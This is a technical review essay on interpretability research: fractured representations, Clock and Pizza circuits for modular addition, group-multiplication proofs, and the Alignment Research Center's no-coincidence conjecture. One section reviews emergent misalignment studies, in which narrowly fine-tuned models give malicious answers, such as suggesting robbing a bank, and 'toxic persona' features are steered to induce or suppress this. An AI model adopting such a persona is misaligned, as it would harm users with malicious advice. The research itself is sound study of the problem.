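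Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms. "Entangled" means things that should vary separately affect one another, as when changing a person's hair colour also changes the trees behind them. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and little interference between mechanisms.

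One objection is that single weights and neurons may be the wrong units. In the rotated two-neuron network described earlier, each neuron looked muddled even though the variables were perfectly separate. To address this, the researchers also moved many weights together in random directions. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still didn't. They acknowledge choosing representative examples that show both networks in their best light, and they published every sweep.

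A harder problem is that Picbreeder selected for this property. A user breeding a skull chose among mutated versions, so a lineage whose mutations produced interesting faces had an advantage over one whose mutations produced noise. Standard training rewards only the final picture. The comparison therefore shows that very different internal structures can produce identical behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about what training produces in a network that must learn thousands of related tasks, where reusing a mechanism might help.

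Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are fractured too. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals, in three trials of each question. They conclude that the model used different algorithms for the two questions. That doesn't follow, because a single adder would make the same mistake if the model misread one of the numbers in the question about birds. Three trials of each question can't distinguish these explanations, but swapping the total from one question into the other could.

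The Llama results are a partial counterexample to the hypothesis. Through standard training, the model learned an addition step that several tasks share, and the neurons for different clocks write in perpendicular directions, so the step seems both unified and fairly well factored. The hypothesis may still hold for other skills or smaller networks.

Two follow-ups study how the quality of a representation affects learning. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a training objective meant to produce unified factored representations. With this objective and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, a transformer grokked in less than a tenth of the steps it needed with weight decay alone. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) presents evidence that better representations help networks keep old skills while learning new ones. Faster learning is consistent with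 more sharing of mechanisms across cases, but measuring it doesn't test that sharing directly.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training is a less controlled intervention on the weights, because the training procedure determines which weights change. It is still useful here, since training one behaviour should affect any other behaviour that depends on the same mechanism.

In emergent misalignment, for example, many different kinds of narrow training cause a similar broad change in a model's behavior. Betley and others found that training a language model on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect in GPT-4o with wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car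 advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

They proposed that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, including malicious ones. Training on the new data, which contains wrong advice, strengthens a malicious character because this makes the model more likely to produce that advice. The character behaves badly on every subject, so the model does too.

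To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from ordinary text and applied the autoencoder to GPT-4o before and after the harmful training. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour best. The most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the models given the harmful training suppressed them. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison.

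The researchers didn't retrain the autoencoder for each dataset, so it gave them a fixed set of features to compare across datasets. But they chose the ten features partly because steering with them worked, so the selection ensured some success. Wang and colleagues also report evidence against a single feature controlling all the misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend crimes but didn't make it state more falsehoods, while steering with a satire feature did. No badly trained model had a pattern of misbehaviour that matched any single feature, and the models trained on insecure code were the most unusual. These results fit a small family of related features better than one evil persona.

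### Replications and corrections

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with individual features raised misbehaviour to as much as 62% in normal models and lowered it close to the usual level in misaligned ones.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), an independent researcher's study of one Qwen model with 14 billion weights, reports a stricter test. Nadaf fixed the subspace before any harmful training. In each of four domains, the model read identical answers with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious, and the difference in activations gave a subspace. The four subspaces overlapped heavily, scoring 0.51, where random subspaces would score below 0.001.

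| Intervention on Nadaf's subspace | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, after harmful training | 27.7% |
| Removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| Added to the original model, at the highest usable dose | 45.4% |

Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. A model that never learns the narrow behaviour has nothing to generalise, so the 0% doesn't show that the subspace specifically causes the generalisation. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, 36% of the misbehaviour disappeared.

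That partial effect agrees with Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They removed a persona direction from a misaligned Qwen model, and its rate of misbehaviour fell from 21% to 10%. If the direction were the only route to misbehaviour, removing it completely should have stopped the rest, so either the models have other routes or the removal was incomplete.

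Drake and Eberstadt also found that the training method affects how often misalignment appears. Training on insecure code produced misaligned answers in 3.4% of cases when they trained only a small set of added weights, but in 0.3% when they trained all the weights. When they steered a model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, misbehaviour rose from about 24% to about 50%. Nadaf removed the direction instead, and misbehaviour fell. Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt's explanation that a constant push away from the direction gives training something to compensate for, whereas removal leaves nothing there to adjust. The effect of an intervention during training therefore depends on how training changes the model in response.

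*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct failure of transfer. Earlier work had found nearly the same misalignment direction in models trained on different harmful datasets, but Li and colleagues point out that those datasets all consisted of advice. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04.

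They then tried to repair the model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A single direction shared by both models should have reduced misalignment in both. But the insecure-code direction may contain information about code as well as about misbehaviour, which would make it a poor estimate of what the two models have in common.

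Format alone accounts for part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as computer functions with the same content, the cosine between the new and original directions was only 0.46 in a Qwen model. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format reduced the broad effect by 52.5% on average. Vetter and colleagues similarly found that training on web pages about villains and domination didn't reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers derived from those pages did.

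This doesn't necessarily contradict Nadaf, who found that code shared the subspace in the *original* model, before harmful training. Nadaf also compared three models after harmful training, but all three had learned from bad advice, so the comparison didn't include insecure code, the case that failed for Li and colleagues. The evidence so far supports a mechanism that the advice datasets share, but insecure code seems to work at least partly through a different one.

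Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation altogether. They found that a model given harmful training misbehaves most on prompts whose activations in the original model lie close to those of the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. Models that had only been told to act evil showed no such pattern on average, but one of the four, Olmo, did. Its correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after harmful training. The distance result is good evidence against a switch that is simply on or off, but it is compatible with a shared persona feature that varies in strength, since such a feature could be more active on prompts that resemble the training data.

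*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training moves the model towards a darker character and also damages its ability to represent different characters. This damage might help explain why removing a persona direction repairs only part of the behaviour, since the removal can't restore distinctions that the model has lost.

There is also some doubt about how easily the effect reverses. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and nearly eliminated the effect with 35 short steps of training on correct health advice, as we might expect if many behaviours depend on a few shared features. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found equally fast recovery, but traced it largely to differences in the length of the training responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.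 Anyone using fast recovery as evidence of a shared mechanism should therefore first check that the two sets of training data don't differ in something as simple as length.

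## Comparing separately trained networks

Training starts from random weights, so two networks that learn the same task begin with unrelated internals. If both end up with the same structure, that structure is unlikely to be an accident of one starting point, and findings about one network may hold for others. The universality hypothesis is that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits.

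Finding the same structure in two networks doesn't show which of the four accounts is right, though. Networks with the same training data will learn the same regularities. If an alignment map can compute a carry by itself, researchers will find a carry in every network they apply it to. The architecture may also allow few other structures. Finding the same structure is therefore more informative when the networks differ in architecture or data as well as in their starting weights.

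### Adding on a clock face

The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around, as on a 12-hour clock where 10 + 3 = 1. Most experiments use a prime such as 59 instead of 12.

Neel Nanda and others first worked out how small transformers do this. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. If there are *p* numbers and *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, the number *a* sits at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). The frequency *k* determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The network can get the angle of the sum from identities such as

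cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.

It then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct. On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. Real networks use several frequencies and add up the scores.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the Clock. They found that some networks instead use another method, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two points.

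| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 210° and 180° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | 210° and 30° | None | 0 |
| 8 + 2 = 10 | 240° and 60° | None | 0 |

The first two midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, and each line corresponds to one answer. But numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, so this method can't distinguish 7 + 1 from 8 + 2. The Pizza's score for an answer is

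|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

The Clock and Pizza methods can both give perfect accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues needed other tests to tell them apart. They compared a transformer with ordinary attention, which they took to be a Clock, to one with constant attention, which they took to be a Pizza.

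One test changes the inputs while keeping the answer the same. The Clock's score for the correct answer shouldn't depend on the difference between the two input numbers, but the Pizza's should. The test's measure is near 0 if the difference explains most of the variation in that score, and near 1 if it explains little. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the other network.

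Another test makes tiny changes to the activations and compares their effects. The Pizza depends only on the sum of the two points, so moving either point by the same small amount has the same effect. The Clock multiplies their coordinates, so the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. For 10 + 3, moving the point for 10 to the right by 0.01 raises the Clock's score for the answer 1 by 0.005, while moving the point for 3 by the same amount has essentially no effect. The similarity between the effects of moving each point was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the other.

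Removing all but one circle from the weights reduced the constant-attention network's accuracy to 32.8%, and to zero for particular differences between the numbers, as expected of a Pizza. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the ordinary network reached 100%. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs of the single-circle constant-attention network, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%, so a fairly good fit to one formula would have been weak evidence without the comparison.

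When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched quite sharply between the two methods. But this analysis included only networks that arranged the numbers in circles. Among networks with perfect accuracy, 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones passed the test for circles. Others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The cut-off was strict and may have excluded some networks with nearly circular arrangements. These figures suggest that circular structure depends on the training set-up, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

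### Are they one algorithm?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem implies that we can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the first remainder is 3, the number is 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second is 10, the number is 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists within that range. We can therefore add two numbers modulo 91 by adding their remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the number that matches both results.

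A prime such as 67 has no factors to use in this way, but a neuron can still group numbers approximately. Suppose a neuron's response to the number *a* is cos(2π · 11*a*/67). The response is 1 for *a* = 0, 0.996 for 6 and 0.982 for 12, but −0.999 for 3. It is almost the same for 0, 6 and 12, as it would be in a test for multiples of 6. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies group the numbers differently, and together they identify the correct answer.

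They also prove how many randomly chosen frequencies, *m*, are enough for the correct answer to win clearly. With *n* numbers, the correct answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, with probability at least ρ, if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, five frequencies are enough for 59 numbers and seven are enough for 1,000. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*. In another test, replacing neurons with fitted sine waves left accuracy at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In the later layers of transformers, the fit also needed terms for the angle of *a* + *b*.

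The weak point is the broad definition of an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that, under this definition, every neuron with a sinusoidal response satisfies their theorem about cosets. Saying that neurons respond to approximate cosets therefore adds little to saying that they respond sinusoidally. The claim about the number of frequencies is easier to refute, and one-layer networks without a trained embedding are an exception to it. They learn all 29 frequencies available for 59 numbers, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

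*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives one reason wave-like neurons might be common. It proves that a network of them adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The waves can start at random points, provided each neuron's output wave is shifted by the sum of the shifts in its two input waves. Many arrangements of such neurons therefore work, but the proof does not show that training will find one.

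### The same disc in both networks

Several of the same researchers later made the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Clock and one as a Pizza. They grouped the neurons after attention by frequency and examined the inputs to each group. In both networks, these inputs formed a flat disc, as expected for a Pizza, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation.

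The earlier tests still found a real difference. Two networks can have the same disc at one point and differ in how attention produces it or in how the output depends on it. The theorem behind the new claim also assumes that each neuron's input is the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. This excludes the Clock's products, so the conclusion depends on how well the assumption fits the networks.

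The same study shows that an architecture can force separately trained networks to be alike. One kind of network adds the embeddings of the two numbers before its first layer, so its neurons have to respond to *a* and *b* in the same way, which produces the disc. Another kind receives the two embeddings side by side, so its neurons can respond to each number separately. In those networks the values formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four dimensions here. We would therefore learn almost nothing from finding a disc in a hundred networks of the first kind about which structures training tends to produce when the architecture allows several. Finding one is more informative in transformers with learned attention, which could have treated the two numbers differently.

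Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count the torus as support for universality, because adding its coordinates in pairs turns it into the disc. That is reasonable if two structures count as the same when one can be projected onto the other in this way. Under a stricter definition, the two kinds of network have different structures.

### Two explanations of group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, roughly a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. For S₅, the network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in order.

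Bilal Chughtai and others trained networks on this task and concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated their set-up for rearrangements of five and six objects and concluded instead that neurons respond to sets of rearrangements, such as the 24 rearrangements of five objects that move object 1 to position 2. On this account, a neuron is nearly inactive if the answer belongs to its set, and otherwise raises the scores of the answers outside the set.

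In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In a common case, the matrices for S₅ permute five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, just as S₅ permutes five objects. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 5² = 25 neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this form if and only if the weights fit both earlier descriptions.

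Their account also explains why networks learn another set of S₅ matrices of the same size much less often, which had puzzled Chughtai's team. The smallest set of vectors that those matrices rearrange has ten members, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons.

The second team had tested its explanation with interventions and got results consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be right and saw the same trend. Passing such a test is therefore only weak support for an explanation, although failing it can refute one.

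### Proving accuracy from an explanation

They therefore used a different test, from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Anyone can establish the accuracy of a small network by trying every input. But someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove that it is accurate with less computation. For S₅ the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
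2. Calculate how far the correct answer leads every other answer in the idealised version.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could change that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible change.

If the correct answer leads by 4 points in the idealised version and the real network can change that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If the lead could change by 5, the proof establishes nothing about that input. An incorrect explanation lowers the guaranteed accuracy but can't make the guarantee false, because the third step compares the idealised version with the real weights.

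Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and applied this test to their own explanation and to the one based on cosets. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for every network. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Testing it took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

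On inspection, 45% of the networks departed from the proposed explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Among the rest, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7%. Every network fitted both of the earlier descriptions, so networks whose individual neurons look alike can still combine them differently.

A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method rewards simplicity as well as accuracy. A low guarantee is much weaker evidence against an explanation, because it may reflect how researchers turned the informal explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues admit, for example, that they may have been too pessimistic about the cosets. Unstructured errors also accumulate through the steps of a proof, which the original study identifies as a key challenge. So far, the method is suited only to small networks.

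McCracken and colleagues conjecture more broadly that networks learn approximate cosets for every group, partly because of the coset study of rearrangements. The neurons in these networks do seem to learn approximate cosets, but that was far from enough to explain how the networks get the right answer.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

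Nobody can list all those networks, so the method makes variants of each of the two networks being compared by changing components that don't affect the task. It then checks whether one variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same network or to those of the other network. Similarity is how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two networks use the same algorithm, each of these two candidates should be more similar about half the time.

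Each round makes two comparisons, one starting from each network. If *s* is the number of times the variant of the same network was at least as close, the score after *n* rounds is

1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

For example, suppose there are 100 rounds. If the same network's variant is closer in 110 of the 200 comparisons, the score is 0.9. If it is closer in 195, the score is 0.05.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, built them into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same algorithm had high scores with one another. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. The score therefore seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are.

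They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing sentences about two people, such as Anna and Tom. Earlier research had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between models from different families. If this is right, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

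This second result is harder to interpret than the first. Models in the same family have similar architectures and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The test with known algorithms has less of this problem because its variants had different architectures. A fairer comparison between language models would include pairs from one family that use different algorithms, and pairs from different families that use the same one. To use the method, researchers also need to know which components they can safely change, and for these models that information came from the earlier circuit studies.

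Another comparison was between two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token. The score was 0.48 for tokens in general and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar. The 0.48 is a useful baseline because two tasks in one network may have similar activations simply because they use the same weights.

### Choosing the level of description

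Sun and Toneva show that whether networks are equivalent depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. All networks that solve a task are equivalent if the interpretation specifies only which output goes with each input, but only identical networks are equivalent if it specifies every weight. Whether the Clock and Pizza networks are the same depends on a similar choice about how much detail to include.

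| What the two networks must share | Are the Clock and Pizza networks the same? |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Yes |
| Neurons that respond in waves, with several frequencies | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| The shape of the values after attention | Yes, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| How the correct answer's score depends on *a* − *b* | No, according to Zhong and colleagues |
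| The particular frequencies | Usually not, even for two networks of the same type |

Researchers who choose the level of description after seeing the results can nearly always find one at which two networks match. Before the comparison, they should therefore write down the variables, the interventions to which both networks must respond alike, and the differences to ignore. For modular addition, the ignored differences might include the order of the neurons and the choice of frequencies. They should also name a pair of networks that should not match. For instance, if the Clock and the Pizza count as the same algorithm, some other network that adds correctly should count as different, perhaps one of those that arrange the numbers along a line.

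How much detail an explanation needs depends on its use. An engineer estimating how many frequencies are enough for 1,000 numbers can ignore the difference between the Clock and the Pizza. The difference matters if the engineer plans to compress the network to three circles, because one of the two networks that Zhong and colleagues tested this way still answered every sum correctly, while the other got almost 9% wrong.

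## Whether a surprising regularity must have an explanation

Using any of the methods so far means assuming that a regularity has some structure behind it. Suppose a network changes the tens digit by exactly one in every sum anyone tries, and researchers find no carry, no clocks and no collection of rules that would account for it. They could keep looking or conclude that the pattern is a coincidence.

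The case for seeking an explanation is that a network with random weights would almost never be this regular by chance, so something in the trained weights must be responsible. Mathematicians use a similar argument for statements they can't prove.

### The digits of pi

Mathematicians widely believe that the ten digits appear equally often in the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked what justifies this belief. His answer is that we know of no reason for any digit to appear more often than the others in the long run, and it would be an outrageous coincidence if one did so without a reason. This relies on his no-coincidence principle, which says that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that works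 on the theory of AI safety, builds on his answer.

Suppose 11% of the first million digits were 3s. If the digits were random, the share would typically be within about 0.03 percentage points of 10%, so an excess of one percentage point would be more than 30 standard deviations. According to the principle, a mathematician could tell us something that made the excess seem natural.

That reason doesn't have to be a proof. It can be a heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity by treating things as independent unless we know of a connection between them. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of the circuit "(*x*₁ and *x*₂) and (*x*₂ and *x*₃)", where each input is true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives 1/16 for the whole circuit. The correct answer is 1/8. Pointing out that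 both brackets use *x*₂ explains the difference.

The no-coincidence principle also differs from ordinary induction. If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, we would expect by induction to find the same share in the next million. The principle implies only that the excess has a reason, and that reason might show that the excess soon disappears. Finding the reason is therefore more useful than another million successful tests for someone who wants to know where a network's regularity ends.

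### A version for circuits

Gowers's principle is hard to refute because the terms "outrageous coincidence" and "reason" are undefined. The Center therefore formulated a precise version for reversible circuits in 2023 and published it in 2025. A reversible circuit passes a string of bits through a series of small gates, each of which can be run backwards, so two different inputs never give the same output.

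Let *C* be a reversible circuit that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits, or *C*: {0,1}³ⁿ → {0,1}³ⁿ. Let *P*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a verifier *V* with two features:

- For every circuit *C* that has the property, there is an advice string π for which *V*(*C*, π) = 1, meaning that *V* accepts.
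- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

Here π is the advice string, a string of bits that serves as the reason, and has nothing to do with the number. The running time of *V* and the length of π must both be polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

To see why the property would be an outrageous coincidence, take *n* = 10. Of all the 30-bit inputs, 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled the 30-bit strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of an output ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is

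(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ exp(−2ⁿ),

which for *n* = 10 is exp(−1,024), or roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten zeros at the end into ten ones. A circuit also has the property if it flips one of the last ten bits and outputs it in one of the last ten places, whatever happens to the other 29 bits. If each circuit has *n*² layers of *n* random gates that act on three bits each, as the Center suggests, then for *n* = 10 roughly one random circuit in 10¹⁰⁶ has this simple structure. That is much more likely than the 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ chance of having the property by luck, so a circuit with the property is far more likely to have it for a reason like this.

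The Center's own experiments also support this. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its researchers report that when they randomly sampled small circuits with the property, the structure responsible for it was very obvious.

But the conjecture covers every circuit with the property, so testing randomly chosen circuits can't settle it. With the suggested layout, there are about 10⁶⁴⁰⁰ circuits for *n* = 10, and each has about a 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ chance of having the property, so we would expect a huge number to have it by luck. For *n* = 20, the chance falls to about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ and there are only about 10⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰ circuits, so we would expect none. The lucky small circuits don't refute the conjecture, because *V* can check every input of a small circuit directly. They do show that a coincidence can be extremely unlikely in any one circuit and still not need a reason, if there are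 enough circuits.

### Versions that failed

The Center's first attempt used circuits that take *n* bits and return a single bit, and the property was that the circuit always returns 1. This had two problems. Deep random circuits mostly return the same bit whatever the input, so always returning 1 isn't surprising. A verifier also wouldn't need an explanation, because it could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1.

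The next version used circuits with 2*n* input bits and *n* output bits, and the property was never returning all zeros. A verifier can't check this by sampling, because for *n* = 100 even a circuit that behaves randomly returns all zeros on only about one input in 10³⁰. But the random circuits were still too predictable. Reversible circuits seem to fix this, because their gates can't lose information, and complexity theorists conjecture that no efficient test can distinguish deep ones from random shuffles.

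Before circuits, the Center's researchers tried graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. They proved that if a graph has far more triangles than chance would produce, a fast algorithm can recognise the excess when given a short hint. But they found the reason for this relatively uninteresting and concluded that counting triangles wasn't a rich enough problem.

### Weaker than a proof

One input ending in *n* zeros whose output also ends in *n* zeros is enough to show that a circuit lacks the property, and anyone can check it by running the circuit once. Showing that there is no such input is much harder in general. Given any circuit *D* that returns one bit, we can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last *n* bits alone if *D*(*x*) = 1 and flips them all if *D*(*x*) = 0, where *x* is the first *n* bits of the reversible circuit's input. This circuit has the property exactly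 when *D* never returns 1. (The Center's footnote accidentally states the opposite.) So a general way to certify the property would also be a general way to certify that a condition can never be met.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that is easy to check, and coNP is the class in which every "no" answer has one. If NP = coNP, then whenever no such input exists, there would be a short certificate of that fact. Most complexity theorists and the Center think NP and coNP are different. If *V* had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The 99% clause makes the conjecture much weaker, because *V* may wrongly accept some circuits as long as they are rare.

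For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2*n* with no visible structure. For each setting of the first *n* bits, the scrambler receives the same 2ⁿ inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in *n* zeros. The property then holds with probability about 1/*e*, or 37%. There may be no efficient way to tell which of these circuits have the property, so *V* can accept them all, including the 63% that lack it. This is allowed because hardly any random circuit leaves *n* bits unchanged.

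The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. The Center calls it a lazy way to avoid specifying how the share should depend on *n* and on the length of π, and suspects that the conjecture would still hold if 99% were replaced by all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. Jacob Hilton, one of its researchers, thinks another version is plausible, in which *V* may wrongly accept any chosen fraction ε of circuits but the computation required grows exponentially in 1/ε.

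An advice string can be very different from what people usually call an explanation. The conjecture doesn't require π to describe the circuit's structure naturally or be understandable to a person. It also doesn't imply that anyone can find π. Finding π may be very hard, just as it can be very hard to find the factors of a large number, even though it is easy to check them by multiplying. The Center also suspects that if the conjecture is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, since a proof would have to rule out every lucky circuit.

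### What random networks do

Whether a network's behaviour is surprising depends on what random networks do. Deep random circuits that return one bit are usually constant, and some random neural networks have a similar problem because they respond to all inputs in almost the same way. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when this happens.

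They consider very wide networks with random weights, scaled so that activations neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. Let σ be the activation function. If the values that a neuron computes for two inputs have correlation *k* at one layer, their correlation at the next is

*f*(*k*) = E[σ(*z*₁)σ(*z*₂)] / E[σ(*z*)²],

where E means the average, *z* follows a standard bell curve, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ do too but with correlation *k*. For *k* = 0 the top of the fraction is the square of the average of σ(*z*), so two unrelated inputs stay unrelated only if that average is zero. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that for any non-linear σ with zero average, the correlation between different inputs decays exponentially with depth, unless one input is a multiple of the other. For any other σ, it doesn't decay to zero.

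The popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a positive average. Subtracting about 0.40 from its output makes the average zero. The formula gives these correlations for two inputs that start at 0.50:

| Activation function | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU minus 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

A regularity across many inputs is therefore weaker evidence of special structure in a deep ReLU network than in one whose outputs are nearly independent. This matters for the earlier controls with untrained networks, because an untrained network is not always a good model of randomness.

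The result also makes wide networks a candidate for a no-coincidence conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson propose one for networks with *n* inputs and *n* outputs, and say they are agnostic about whether it is true. The supposedly rare property in their conjecture is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s gives an output whose numbers are all negative.

As stated, however, this property doesn't seem rare. Each of the *n* outputs is negative half the time, so a given input makes them all negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 2ⁿ inputs we would expect one such case, and the chance of none is again about 37%. No verifier could accept every network with this property and still reject 99% of random ones. A rarer property would avoid this problem. For example, the same estimate gives a probability of exp(−2^(*n*/2)) that no input makes the first half of the outputs all negative.

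Even then, the estimate would go beyond their theorem, which covers a fixed set of inputs and leaves a dependence between outputs that is only polynomially small in the width. Earlier work established exponentially small dependence for random reversible circuits.

### Competing with sampling

The verifier in the conjecture only accepts or rejects, but to judge an explanation of a real network, researchers need a measure of how good it is. The Center now uses a measure based on prediction. The obvious way to estimate a network's average output over random inputs is to run it on many of them and average the results. With 1/ε² runs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of 1% of a standard deviation.

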